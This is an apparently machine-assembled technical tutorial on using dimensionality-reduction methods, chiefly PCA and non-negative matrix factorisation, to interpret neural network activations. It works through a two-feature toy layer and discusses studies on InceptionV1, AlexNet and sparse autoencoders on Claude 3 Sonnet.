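# Dimensionality-reduction methods for interpreting neural activations: PCA, ICA, NMF, t-SNE, UMAP and autoencoders

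## Activations, bases and what a reduction method must be able to do

A neural network computes its output layer by layer, and each layer passes a vector of numbers, called an activation, to the next. A layer may produce one activation for a whole input, for each token of text (a word or a piece of one) or for each position in an image. Activations in current networks have hundreds or thousands of entries, and people usually learn little from reading the entries one at a time. Dimensionality reduction uses statistical methods to describe long vectors with different numbers, usually fewer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, apply these methods to recorded activations in the hope that the new numbers will be easier to understand.

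The practice is older than deep learning. Jeffrey Elman's work from 1991 used principal component analysis (PCA) to follow the internal state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The procedure has changed little since. A researcher feeds a range of unlabelled inputs to the network, collects the activations, applies an unsupervised method to them, and hopes that structure in the activations corresponds to structure in the computation (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

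PCA returns orthogonal directions ordered by the variance they carry. Independent component analysis (ICA) returns directions whose scores are as independent as possible, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) builds each activation only by adding parts. t-SNE and UMAP place activations on a map that keeps near neighbours close together. Autoencoders are small networks that learn to rebuild their own input. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation from a few active units out of a very large set, and is now the most popular tool for interpreting language models.

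### The activation matrix and its bases

All of these methods start from an activation matrix X with n rows and d columns. Each row is one recorded activation, made up of d numbers, and each column holds the values of one coordinate across all the inputs. For a single layer of a language model, a thousand texts of 500 tokens each give half a million rows, one per token.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the rows often come from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez and colleagues write this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of every attention module and MLP so far. (Attention modules move information between token positions; MLPs transform each position on its own.) Dozens of components may therefore have contributed to a single number in the residual stream.

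A basis is a set of d directions such that every activation can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The d numbers that the computer stores are the weights in the standard basis, whose i-th direction has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that this basis is not special for word embeddings. Multiplying the embeddings by a random invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by the inverse of M, changes the number in every coordinate but leaves the model's behavior exactly the same. They call such a basis non-privileged, and the standard basis of the residual stream is another example.

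Inside an MLP, by contrast, a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the coordinates would change what the layer computes. This makes the basis privileged, and Elhage and colleagues mostly keep the word "neuron" for the coordinates of a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features, the properties of the input that the network represents, more likely to line up with single neurons, but does not guarantee it.

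### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* shows one in an image model that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. Geva and colleagues (2020) found that the neurons they examined in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum.

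*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model Anthropic released in 2024. The team trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream halfway through the model, then inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random latents, the components of an autoencoder. The neurons were clearly harder to interpret and typically activated in several unrelated contexts. The team also checked whether the latents simply reproduced neurons in earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so most of them were new directions rather than copies of single neurons.

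An invented layer with two neurons shows how a neuron can respond to more than one feature even when the features themselves are distinct. The layer represents two features, with directions a1 = (1, 0) and a2 = (0.6, 0.8). Each feature is present with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and always at strength 1, so only four activations can occur.

| Features present | Activation | Probability |
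|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0.81 |
| first only | a1 = (1, 0) | 0.09 |
| second only | a2 = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.09 |
| both | a1 + a2 = (1.6, 0.8) | 0.01 |

The first neuron takes the value 1 for the first feature and 0.6 for the second, so it is polysemantic. The second neuron responds to the second feature alone. Now take a1 and a2 themselves as the basis. An activation x = (x1, x2) has the scores

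s1 = x1 − 0.75 · x2 and s2 = 1.25 · x2,

and these are 0 or 1 in every row, exactly as the features are absent or present. An interpreter who knew a1 and a2 would have nothing left to do. But the interpreter has only the rows of X. Which method recovers a1 and a2 from the rows alone?

The example assumes that features add, and there is some direct evidence that they do in real networks. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) generated a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both, and passed them through a vision transformer. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures was close to the activation for the third. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat. Across ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's activations and absent in the raw pixels. The sample is small, and Barez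 and colleagues list enough counterexamples, including features that interact non-linearly, that linear representation is better treated as an approximation that holds in some settings.

### More features than dimensions

The invented layer has as many features as dimensions, but according to the superposition hypothesis, real networks have many more features than dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a small network trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. They varied how often the features occurred. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

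This is possible on a large scale because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in an n-dimensional space grows exponentially with n, even though at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. When one feature is active, it causes interference, making readings along its neighbours' directions slightly above or below zero. Rarity matters so much in the experiment because rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a non-linear step such as ReLU can filter out small false readings.

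In the two-feature layer, interference appears when we estimate the first feature's score by taking the dot product of the activation with a1. If only the second feature is present, the result is 0.6 instead of 0. The formula for s1 above removes this error, but no such formula exists for three features in the same plane, because two numbers cannot determine three unknown scores. Choosing between the possible answers requires another assumption, usually sparsity, which means that few features are present at once. Klindt and colleagues draw on compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that gives conditions under which sparsity is enough to recover the original features up to their order.

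Superposition would also limit several of the older methods, because they cannot identify more directions than the activation has dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues give this as a key reason why PCA and its relatives have fallen behind on language models. An SAE can be overcomplete, meaning that it has more latents than the activation has dimensions. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents.

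Whether large language models work this way is still open, and polysemantic neurons do not prove that they do. As Barez and colleagues point out, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that such neurons can arise when there are no more features than neurons, and sparse methods can return readable components even where there is no superposition. The two-neuron layer above also has a polysemantic neuron without having more features than neurons. A method's limit of d components therefore matters only if the layer holds more than d features worth finding.

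### Fit, transform and inverse

Interpreting activations requires up to three operations from a reduction method, which software such as the Python library scikit-learn calls fit, transform and inverse transform. Fitting learns the method's components from the activation matrix. Transforming turns an activation into scores, one per component. The inverse transform turns scores back into an activation.

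PCA shows all three in a few lines. Subtract from each column of X its mean, then compute the singular value decomposition and keep the k largest terms. In the notation of scikit-learn's *Decomposing signals in components (matrix factorization problems)*,

X ≈ U_k Σ_k V_kᵀ.

Fitting the method means finding the k columns of V_k, which are the components. Multiplying a centred activation by V_k gives its scores, whether or not the activation was in the original data. Multiplying the scores by V_kᵀ and adding the means turns them back into an activation.

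Fitting an SAE means training the small network to make the squared reconstruction error small while a penalty on the scores keeps most of them at zero. The transform multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a constant and applies ReLU. The inverse multiplies each latent's direction by its score, sums the results and adds a fixed offset.

After the fit, the first step is to find out what a component responds to. Templeton and colleagues ranked the texts in their dataset by how strongly they activated each latent and read the top 20. For one latent, nearly all of the strongest examples referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. This step requires scores only for the data used in the fit.

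A method needs a transform that can score activations it was not fitted on, because researchers use new inputs to test their first guess about what a latent represents. One latent in the same study was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python function, so it might have been a detector of typing errors. The team found that it was inactive on the same misspelling in English prose but active on division by zero and on invalid arguments, and they settled on the label "errors in code".

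The third job of a reduction method is to support interventions. Researchers remove a component from an activation (ablation) or add to it (steering), then observe how the network's behavior changes. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the code-error latent at three times its highest recorded value, Claude 3 Sonnet produced an error message for a correct program. When they gave it a faulty program and set the latent to a large negative value, the model predicted the output the program would have had without the bug. Interventions require a way to map components back to activation space. A t-SNE map doesn't provide one, so it can only suggest where to look. Most methods also require the researcher to choose the number of components, k, before fitting, and in some of them changing k changes every component.

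### Exact inverse and reconstruction

If a linear method keeps k = d independent components, nothing is lost. The inverse returns the original activation exactly, and the scores are the same information in another basis. With k < d the inverse returns an approximation, and the remainder is the reconstruction error:

x = x̂ + e,

where x is the activation, x̂ its reconstruction and e the error. Since x is on record, e is known for each activation.

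Reconstructions are still imperfect when there are more components than dimensions. In the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2024) that replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. The model's loss in predicting text rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Engels and colleagues (2024) could predict much of the reconstruction error's direction and size from the activation with a linear formula, which suggests that the SAEs miss something systematic.

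In some methods the inverse is an estimate. Kernel PCA, a non-linear version of PCA, has no formula for mapping reduced data back to the original space, so scikit-learn fits a separate regression to do this.

Exact reconstruction does not show that a method has found the right components. In the two-feature layer, the original neurons reproduce every activation without error, but so do a1 and a2 and any other pair of directions that do not lie on one line, so reconstruction error cannot distinguish between these pairs. Each method therefore needs a further criterion, which may be variance, independence, non-negativity or sparsity, and whether it finds the right components depends on whether that criterion suits the data.

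### Editing by difference

An activation x equals g(s) + e, where s is the scores, g is the inverse that maps them back to an activation, and e is the error. *SAIF* (2025), a framework for steering how models follow instructions, uses this identity for SAEs. An interpreter who changes one score can either keep e or discard it.

The direct way is to change s to s′, compute g(s′) and replace x with the result. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) shifts or scales selected scores in the speech-recognition model Whisper, then replaces the original activation with the decoded vector. This discards the error e, so the network may behave differently even if s′ equals s, and an observer cannot tell how much of a change came from the edit.

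Editing by difference maps only the change back and adds it to the original activation:

x′ = x + g(s′) − g(s).

If s′ equals s, then x′ equals x and the network runs as before. For a linear inverse, the fixed offset cancels, and changing the score of component j means adding (s′_j − s_j) times its direction to x. The simplest case is steering as *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) defines it, which adds a latent's direction directly to the hidden state.

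Suppose a method has found a1 in the two-feature layer but not a2, and computes its one score as the dot product with a1. When both features are present, the activation is (1.6, 0.8), the score is 1.6, the reconstruction is (1.6, 0) and the error is (0, 0.8). If we then raise the score by 1, replacement gives (2.6, 0), which removes the second feature. Editing by difference gives (2.6, 0.8), which is 2·a1 + a2, so the first feature has increased by 1 and the second is unchanged.

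Ablation works less well in the same layer. Setting the first feature's score to zero by difference gives (0, 0.8), where the feature's true score is −0.6 instead of 0. The method had given a score of 1.6 to a feature of strength 1, because interference from a2 added 0.6, and the edit subtracted the full 1.6. Editing by difference preserves what the method failed to reconstruct, but it does not correct a wrong score. If part of a concept is in the reconstruction error, ablation leaves that part in place.

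The size of the reconstruction error can help determine when to edit a model's activations. The steering method in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), built for the image-and-text model CLIP, computes for each image the fraction of variance that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct, and doesn't steer CLIP if that fraction is above a threshold. This avoids harmful edits on unfamiliar images but also prevents some edits that would have helped.

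### What "meaningful" can mean

When researchers call a component meaningful, they may have any of four properties in mind.

A component is describable if people can say what its high-scoring examples have in common. One test is word intrusion, in which a person sees words that score high on a component, plus one that does not belong, and picks the odd one out. Klindt and colleagues report a study of word vectors by Murphy and colleagues (2012) in which precision on an interpretability task rose from 46% for singular value decomposition to 92% for a sparse, non-negative method. The two methods predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, so a set of components can become far easier to describe without carrying more information. Describability also depends on what the reader knows. Elhage and colleagues decline to define features by it, since a network that predicts protein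 structure may rely on chemistry that nobody understands yet.

A component may be predictive, meaning that its score indicates whether a concept is present. Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade about a thousand activating examples for each of four latents, and found that when a latent was strongly active, its concept was reliably present. They left largely open how often the concept occurs without the latent becoming active, which was harder to measure.

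A component may be causally effective, meaning that changing its score changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Barez and colleagues require both prediction and causal relevance before they call something a feature. Prediction alone is weak evidence that a component is interpretable or causally effective. For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues built a direction by subtracting the activation on a negative example from the activation on a positive one. They could not interpret any of these directions from the examples that activated them most strongly, and most of the directions failed to steer the model. Because they used so few examples per concept, this result does not count against directions built from larger sets.

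The most demanding sense is that the network uses the component when it processes ordinary inputs. Steering does not establish this, because it can push a component well outside its normal range. To make Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers fixed the bridge latent at ten times its highest recorded value. A latent for addition in the same model provides better evidence. It was active on the names of functions that add, including functions that only call another function that adds. When the model worked out the result of such code, this latent was among the ten with the strongest estimated influence on the answer. Even then, the component may be one of several representations of the same thing. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that switches refusals on and off need not be the only way a model encodes refusal.

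Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check a method's output against. In the two-feature layer, the features are a1 and a2 by construction, so a method passes if it returns those two directions, in either order and at any length.

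## Principal component analysis on image classifiers

In the two-feature layer, the task is to find a1 = (1, 0) and a2 = (0.6, 0.8) from the recorded activations alone. PCA returns orthogonal directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It has an exact solution and a simple inverse, so it is a natural first method to try on new activations.

### Fitting and inverting PCA

Subtracting the mean activation m from every row of X gives the centred matrix X_c, and the covariance matrix is

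C = X_cᵀ X_c / n.

C is a d × d matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and its other entries measure how much pairs of coordinates vary together. The variance along the direction of any vector v of length 1 is vᵀCv.

The next step is to find the eigenvectors of C. An eigenvector v_j is a direction that C scales without turning, which means C v_j = λ_j v_j. The eigenvalue λ_j equals the variance of the activations along v_j. Because C is symmetric, it has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another. The principal components are these eigenvectors, sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The singular value decomposition gives the same directions without computing C. The sign of each component is arbitrary because v and −v carry the same variance.

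With the first k components as the columns of V_k, the scores of an activation x and its reconstruction are

s = V_kᵀ (x − m) and x̂ = m + V_k s.

With k = d, V_d V_dᵀ is the identity matrix and x̂ equals x. With fewer components, x̂ is the least-squares projection of x, the closest point to x that can be written as m plus a linear combination of the k components. The mean squared error on the fitted data equals the sum of the eigenvalues left out, and no other choice of k directions makes it smaller.

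The eigenvectors do not depend on k, the number of components kept, so the components are nested. A researcher who asks for twenty components instead of ten gets the same ten followed by ten more, so they can fit PCA once and choose k afterwards.

### What it costs

For n = 1 million activations of d = 2,304 numbers each, computing the covariance matrix takes about n · d², or 5.3 trillion, multiply-adds. Computing its eigenvectors takes about d³, or 12 billion, up to a constant factor. The covariance accounts for nearly all the arithmetic, which grows only in proportion to the number of activations. A modern graphics processor can finish it in seconds. Recording the activations usually takes far longer. A language model with two billion parameters performs roughly two billion multiply-adds per token, so running it on a million tokens takes several hundred times as much arithmetic as computing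 the covariance.

Memory can be a tighter limit. At four bytes per number, the activations take up 9.2 gigabytes and the covariance matrix only 21 megabytes. Scikit-learn's standard PCA needs all the data in memory at once, but its incremental version reads the data in batches and gives a nearly identical result.

A third option, the randomised solver, estimates only the leading k components. According to the formulas in scikit-learn's documentation, this divides the running time by d/k when there are more activations than dimensions, or by about 46 for 50 components here. According to the same documentation, this solver's inverse transform does not exactly invert its transform. A researcher who plans to replace activations with their reconstructions should use the exact solver or measure the discrepancy first. Editing by difference is less affected, since it still leaves the activation unchanged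 when no score changes.

### PCA on the two-feature layer

The mean activation in the two-feature layer is (0.16, 0.08), and the covariance matrix is

C = [0.1224, 0.0432; 0.0432, 0.0576].

The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 0.144 and 0.036, so the first component carries 80% of the variance and the second 20%. The components are (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5. They point along a1 + a2 and a1 − a2, rather than along a1 and a2 themselves, because the two features are equally long and equally variable.

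| Features present | Activation | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | −0.179 | 0 |
| first only | (1, 0) | 0.716 | 0.447 |
| second only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.716 | −0.447 |
| both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.610 | 0 |

Each feature adds 2/√5, or 0.894, to the first score. (The scores in the table are 0.179 lower because of the centring.) The first component therefore shows how many features are present but not which ones. If we keep only this component, the inverse maps both single-feature activations to (0.8, 0.4), halfway between a1 and a2. We can then no longer distinguish the features, because they differ only in the component we dropped, which held 20% of the variance.

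Keeping both components makes the inverse exact, but the components are still hard to interpret. The second score is positive for one feature and negative for the other, so an interpreter might mistake two unrelated features for opposite ends of a single scale. Intervening on one component also changes both features. Suppose only the first feature is present and we ablate the first component by setting its score to its average, zero. The activation becomes (0.36, −0.32), in which the first feature has weakened to strength 0.6 and the second, which was absent, has strength −0.4.

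Even if the two features lay at right angles, with a2 equal to (0, 1), PCA might not recover them. Both would still have variance 0.09, as would every other direction in the plane, so PCA could return any perpendicular pair. PCA reliably recovers additive features like these only if they are uncorrelated, lie at right angles and differ in variance. Real features may not meet these conditions, so it is useful to check what PCA returns on networks whose features researchers already partly know.

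### Edges and colours in InceptionV1

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, ran such a check on InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. They borrowed the term "tuning dimension" from neuroscience, where it means a stimulus attribute, such as the angle of an edge, that accounts for much of the variance in a group of neurons' responses. Researchers had found a few tuning dimensions in artificial networks by hand, and the team wanted to find them automatically.

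They passed a million random ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded one activation per photograph, at a random position to avoid favouring whatever usually appears in the middle. They then fitted a reduction method and chose 32 evenly spaced scores along one component. The method needed an inverse transform so that they could turn each score into a target activation. For each target, they optimised an image so that the layer's response at every position pointed as closely as possible in the target's direction. This produced a strip of pictures in which some attribute, such as the spacing of stripes, might change from one end to the other.

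To test it against a known answer, the team built an artificial layer from 28 Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades towards its border and responds to similar stripes or edges in an image. The first layer of InceptionV1 contains many similar filters. The artificial ones differed in frequency (stripe spacing), angle and phase (the position of the light and dark bands). The team compared four methods, each with three and six components: PCA, ICA, NMF and locally linear embedding, a non-linear method designed to preserve each point's relation to its nearest neighbours.

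| Attribute of the Gabor filters | PCA | ICA | NMF | Locally linear embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | found | found | not found | not found |
| Angle | not found | found | not found | not found |
| Phase | found | found | not found | not found |

Changing the number of components did not change the results in the table. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA may have missed angle because its components must be orthogonal, a constraint that ICA does not have. The NMF strips showed no meaningful change from end to end. The pictures along the locally linear embedding components differed a great deal, but in no apparent order.

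The true tuning dimensions of the first two layers of InceptionV1 itself were not known, so the team relied on an earlier manual study of those neurons, which led it to expect seven dimensions in each layer: the three Gabor attributes and four colour contrasts. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA found five in the first layer, missing frequency and the green-red contrast, and six in the second, missing only the green-red contrast.

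PCA thus found frequency but missed angle in the artificial layer, and found angle but missed frequency in the first layer of the real network. Orthogonality may explain both misses, but it does not predict which attribute PCA will miss. The judgments were also subjective, because a person looked at each strip and decided whether it showed one of the expected attributes. The team acknowledged the risk of confirmation bias and printed the strips so that readers could judge for themselves. Later layers were harder to interpret because they have more neurons with more complex responses, and nobody had a clear list of attributes to expect. Interpreting one dimension took about two minutes.

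### Principal components against neurons in AlexNet

Dey (2021) reports in *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization* that a simpler and much better way of drawing the strips removed the restriction to early layers. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* to compare principal components with neurons in every layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier also trained on ImageNet. They picked real image patches whose activations lay closest to evenly spaced points along a component or neuron, instead of optimising artificial images. Their interactive page extends the strips to two residual networks and a vision transformer.

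They wanted explanations to be interpretable and also complete, meaning faithful to what the network does. The equation for a layer is complete, but hardly anyone can read it, and a readable account of a few striking neurons may leave out most of what the layer does.

The first measure of completeness was the share of the activations' variance that a set of directions explains. In the first fully connected layer, Dey and colleagues needed 42 principal components to explain 80% of the variance, compared with 2,782 neurons when they took the most variable neurons first. PCA could not have done worse than individual neurons, because no set of 42 orthogonal directions can explain more variance than the first 42 components. But if the layer's 4,096 neurons had varied independently and equally, PCA would have needed about 3,277 components to reach 80%. Needing only 42 means that the neurons are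 strongly correlated, so examining them one at a time repeatedly shows the same variation.

For the second measure, ablation, the team removed directions one after another, starting with the most variable, and tracked how often AlexNet's top prediction was correct. In most layers, removing the leading principal components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of the most variable neurons. The leading components therefore have a causal effect on the output. But each component also holds more variance than a neuron, so each step removed more of the activation, and a comparison at equal variance removed would have been fairer. A fall in accuracy also doesn't identify what information the network lost. In the two-feature layer, for example, ablating the first component disturbs both features.

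A user study tested interpretability with 22 participants. For each component or neuron, they saw two versions of its strip, one in the right order and one shuffled, and had to choose the one with a coherent transition from left to right. A participant who cannot tell them apart has not understood what the dimension represents. On average, participants did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer. The gap was widest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

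This is better evidence than a researcher's own labels, because each question had a correct answer. But it measures only whether people can see an order. They did not have to name what was changing or predict where a new image would fall. A component can pass this test without matching any feature of the network. The second component in the two-feature layer might well pass, since its strip would start with images containing one feature and end with images containing the other. The result supports the claim that AlexNet's leading components are easier to follow than its most variable neurons, but not the claim that the network computes with those components.

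An earlier study of AlexNet gives some support to the idea that individual neurons are more meaningful than arbitrary directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counts the distinct visual concepts that line up with single units of a layer. In an AlexNet trained to recognise places, a random rotation of the fifth convolutional layer reduced this count by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less, and full rotations also lowered it in versions trained on ImageNet and on a larger set of places. If all directions in the layer were equally meaningful, rotation should not have changed the count.

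The two findings are compatible. One study compares neurons with random directions by how well they match labelled concepts, while the other compares neurons with principal components by whether a strip shows a visible order. The findings could both hold if AlexNet's neurons are partly aligned with its features and groups of neurons share much of their variation. Neither study shows whether principal components would match more labelled concepts than neurons do.

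### Variance and meaning

The main objection to PCA is that the variance along a direction does not measure how much that direction matters to the network. This follows from Elhage and colleagues' argument about non-privileged bases. Suppose we multiply one direction of an activation by 10 and divide the weights that read it by 10. The network's output stays the same, but the variance along that direction grows a hundredfold, and PCA may now return it as the first component even if it used to rank near the end. How much a direction matters depends partly on the weights that read it, which PCA does not use. Only rotations are safe, because the components rotate with the activations and the scores do not change.

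This problem arises in practice in many language models, where a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values at a small number of tokens, often the first token of a text. PCA centers its input but does not scale it, according to scikit-learn's documentation. Because variance depends on squared deviations from the mean, a few such values can outweigh everything else.

Suppose each text has 500 tokens and the activations have 2,304 uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. Adding 1,000 to one coordinate at the first token of every text changes only one token in 500, but it adds a variance of 0.002 × 0.998 × 1,000², or 1,996, compared with 2,304 for all the ordinary variation together. The first component would then carry about 46% of the total variance, and its score would show little except whether a token comes first. A researcher could correctly report that one component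 explains nearly half of the layer's variance, yet learn almost nothing about how the model represents text. Ablating the component might not reveal the problem, because a network may depend on these large values to work at all.

One simple remedy is to leave the affected tokens out of the fit, if they are easy to identify. Another is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting. This keeps any one coordinate from dominating, but it makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates, which is arbitrary in the residual stream. The whitening option in scikit-learn doesn't help, because it rescales the scores after PCA has chosen the components.

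Orthogonality is a separate difficulty, which arises even in a layer with no extreme values. PCA requires each component to be at right angles to all earlier ones, whether or not the network's features are at right angles to each other. The two-feature layer is an example of this problem.

A single attribute can also spread over several components. If the activations trace a circle as an edge rotates, the angle alone locates an activation on the circle, but PCA needs two components to reconstruct it. Researchers therefore distinguish the number of components that explain, say, 90% of the variance from the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate an activation on a possibly curved surface. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) describes a comparison of the two by Ansuini and colleagues (2019), who used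 methods designed for curved surfaces and found that the intrinsic dimension first rises through the layers of a network and then falls drastically. AlexNet's fully connected layer may therefore represent fewer or more attributes than its 42 components.

These objections apply more to single components than to the space the components span together. Suppose a1 and a2 lay in a layer with 2,304 coordinates, surrounded by weak noise. The first two principal components would still be mixtures of the two features, but they would span very nearly the same plane as a1 and a2. A method with a different criterion could then search for the features in two dimensions instead of 2,304. Many uses of ICA begin with this kind of reduction. Keeping too few components is risky, because a rare or faint feature may contribute less variance than the noise does, and once PCA has discarded its direction, no later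 method can recover it from the scores.

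## Non-negative matrix factorisation, from image classifiers to language models

In the two-feature layer, ablating a PCA component left an absent feature at a strength of −0.4. Negative strengths are hard to interpret, because something like a dog can't be less than absent from an image. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires all values in its components and scores to be zero or positive, so it can build an activation only by adding components together.

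### The objective and the updates

NMF approximates the activation matrix by a product of two smaller matrices:

X ≈ S W, with every entry of S and W at least zero.

The n × k matrix S holds the scores, and the k rows of W are the components. Fitting means choosing S and W to make ½‖X − SW‖² small, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. NMF does not subtract the mean first, because the centred matrix would contain negative numbers.

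No formula gives the best S and W together. With one of them fixed, finding the other is a well-behaved least-squares problem, so most algorithms alternate between the two. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed the best-known procedure, a pair of multiplicative updates:

S ← S ⊙ (X Wᵀ) ⊘ (S W Wᵀ)

W ← W ⊙ (Sᵀ X) ⊘ (Sᵀ S W)

The symbols ⊙ and ⊘ stand for multiplying and dividing entry by entry. In the rule for S, XWᵀ measures how well each activation matches each component, and SWWᵀ is the same measurement for the current reconstruction. The score grows if the reconstruction falls short, because the ratio is then above 1, and shrinks if it overshoots. Positive starting values never turn negative, so the algorithm needs no separate step to keep them non-negative.

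The rule is gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry. The gradient of the error with respect to S is SWWᵀ − XWᵀ, and step sizes of S ⊘ (SWWᵀ) give the formula above. Lee and Seung proved that no update increases the error.

For example, suppose the components are a1 = (1, 0) and a2 = (0.6, 0.8), the activation is (0.6, 0.8), and both scores start at 1. The components' dot products with the activation are 0.6 and 1. Their dot products with the reconstruction, (1.6, 0.8), are both 1.6, so the scores become 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 and 1/1.6 = 0.625. The next update gives 0.3 and 0.735. The scores are approaching the correct values, 0 and 1, although the first never reaches zero.

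NMF can settle at a poor solution even if its error never rises during fitting. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the starting values greatly affect the result, and different algorithms may reach different solutions for the same objective. Under the multiplicative updates, an entry that starts at exactly zero also stays there, even if another value would be better. Careful researchers therefore fit NMF several times and check which components recur.

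Each round of updates takes about 2 · n · d · k multiply-adds. For the million activations of 2,304 numbers in the PCA example, with k = 100, that is 0.46 trillion, less than a tenth of the number needed to compute the covariance matrix. But NMF may need hundreds or thousands of rounds, and a thousand rounds would take about 87 times as many multiply-adds as the covariance matrix.

### Why addition tends to give parts

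If a factorisation is exact, no component can add more to a neuron than its value in the activation, because no other component can subtract the excess. When a neuron is at zero, every component with a positive score in that activation must therefore be zero at that neuron too. This means a component that covers many neurons can be used only when all of them are active, while one that covers a small group of neurons that are often active together can be used in many activations.

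Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, made NMF widely known by applying it to photographs of faces and to encyclopedia text. On the faces, it returned parts such as eyes and noses. NMF tends to produce such parts, but in scikit-learn's documentation this claim is limited to NMF "when carefully constrained". Lee and Seung compare NMF with PCA and vector quantisation. PCA spreads each activation over many components that partly cancel one another. Vector quantisation assigns each activation to a single prototype, so it cannot describe an activation as a combination. NMF combines several components without cancellation.

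Activations after a ReLU suit NMF because they are never negative and usually contain many zeros, and each zero restricts which components the factorisation can use. The residual stream is a poor match because its entries take both signs and its basis is arbitrary. NMF depends on the choice of basis, since rotating the activations changes which factorisations the non-negativity constraint allows.

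### Scoring and rebuilding an activation

To score a new activation x, a researcher keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative scores s that minimise ½‖x − sW‖². This non-negative least-squares problem has only k unknowns. Solving it takes longer than PCA's single multiplication, but every local minimum is also a global minimum, and the solution is unique if the components are linearly independent.

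Solving for all the scores together also removes the interference between a1 and a2. For the activation (0.6, 0.8), the first feature, which is absent, now gets a score of 0 instead of 0.6.

The inverse is the product sW, which is linear, so editing by difference works as before. But the reconstruction may be inexact even when there are as many components as dimensions. Rebuilding the activation (0, 1) exactly from components a1 and a2 would require scores of −0.75 and 1.25. NMF scores cannot be negative, so the best scores are 0 and 0.8, which rebuild (0.48, 0.64). The researcher must also choose k before fitting, since NMF components are not nested.

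### Many factorisations of the two-feature layer

With k = 2, NMF can reproduce the two-feature layer exactly, and one of the two components must then point along (1, 0). This is because the activation (1, 0) has a zero in its second place, so any component that contributes to it must have a zero there too. The other component can be (t, 0.8), up to scaling, for any t between 0 and 0.6. The table gives the two scores for three choices of t.

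| Features present | Activation | t = 0.6 | t = 0.3 | t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| first only | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| second only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 and 1 | 0.3 and 1 | 0.6 and 1 |
| both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 and 1 | 1.3 and 1 | 1.6 and 1 |

At t = 0.6 the components are the true features. At t = 0 they are the original neurons, one of them rescaled, so a researcher who used NMF because of a polysemantic neuron might get the same neuron back. All the choices have zero reconstruction error.

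The score for the second feature is correct in every column, but its component is wrong unless t = 0.6. The component (0, 0.8) equals a2 − 0.6 · a1, so steering by adding it to an activation strengthens the second feature but also weakens the first.

Adding sparsity to NMF can mean preferring sparse scores or sparse components, and the two can have opposite results. Preferring sparse scores selects the true features. At t = 0.6 an activation uses 0.2 components on average. At any smaller t the average is 0.29, because an activation with only the second feature then needs both components. Preferring sparse components returns the neurons instead, because (0, 0.8) has one non-zero entry and (0.6, 0.8) has two.

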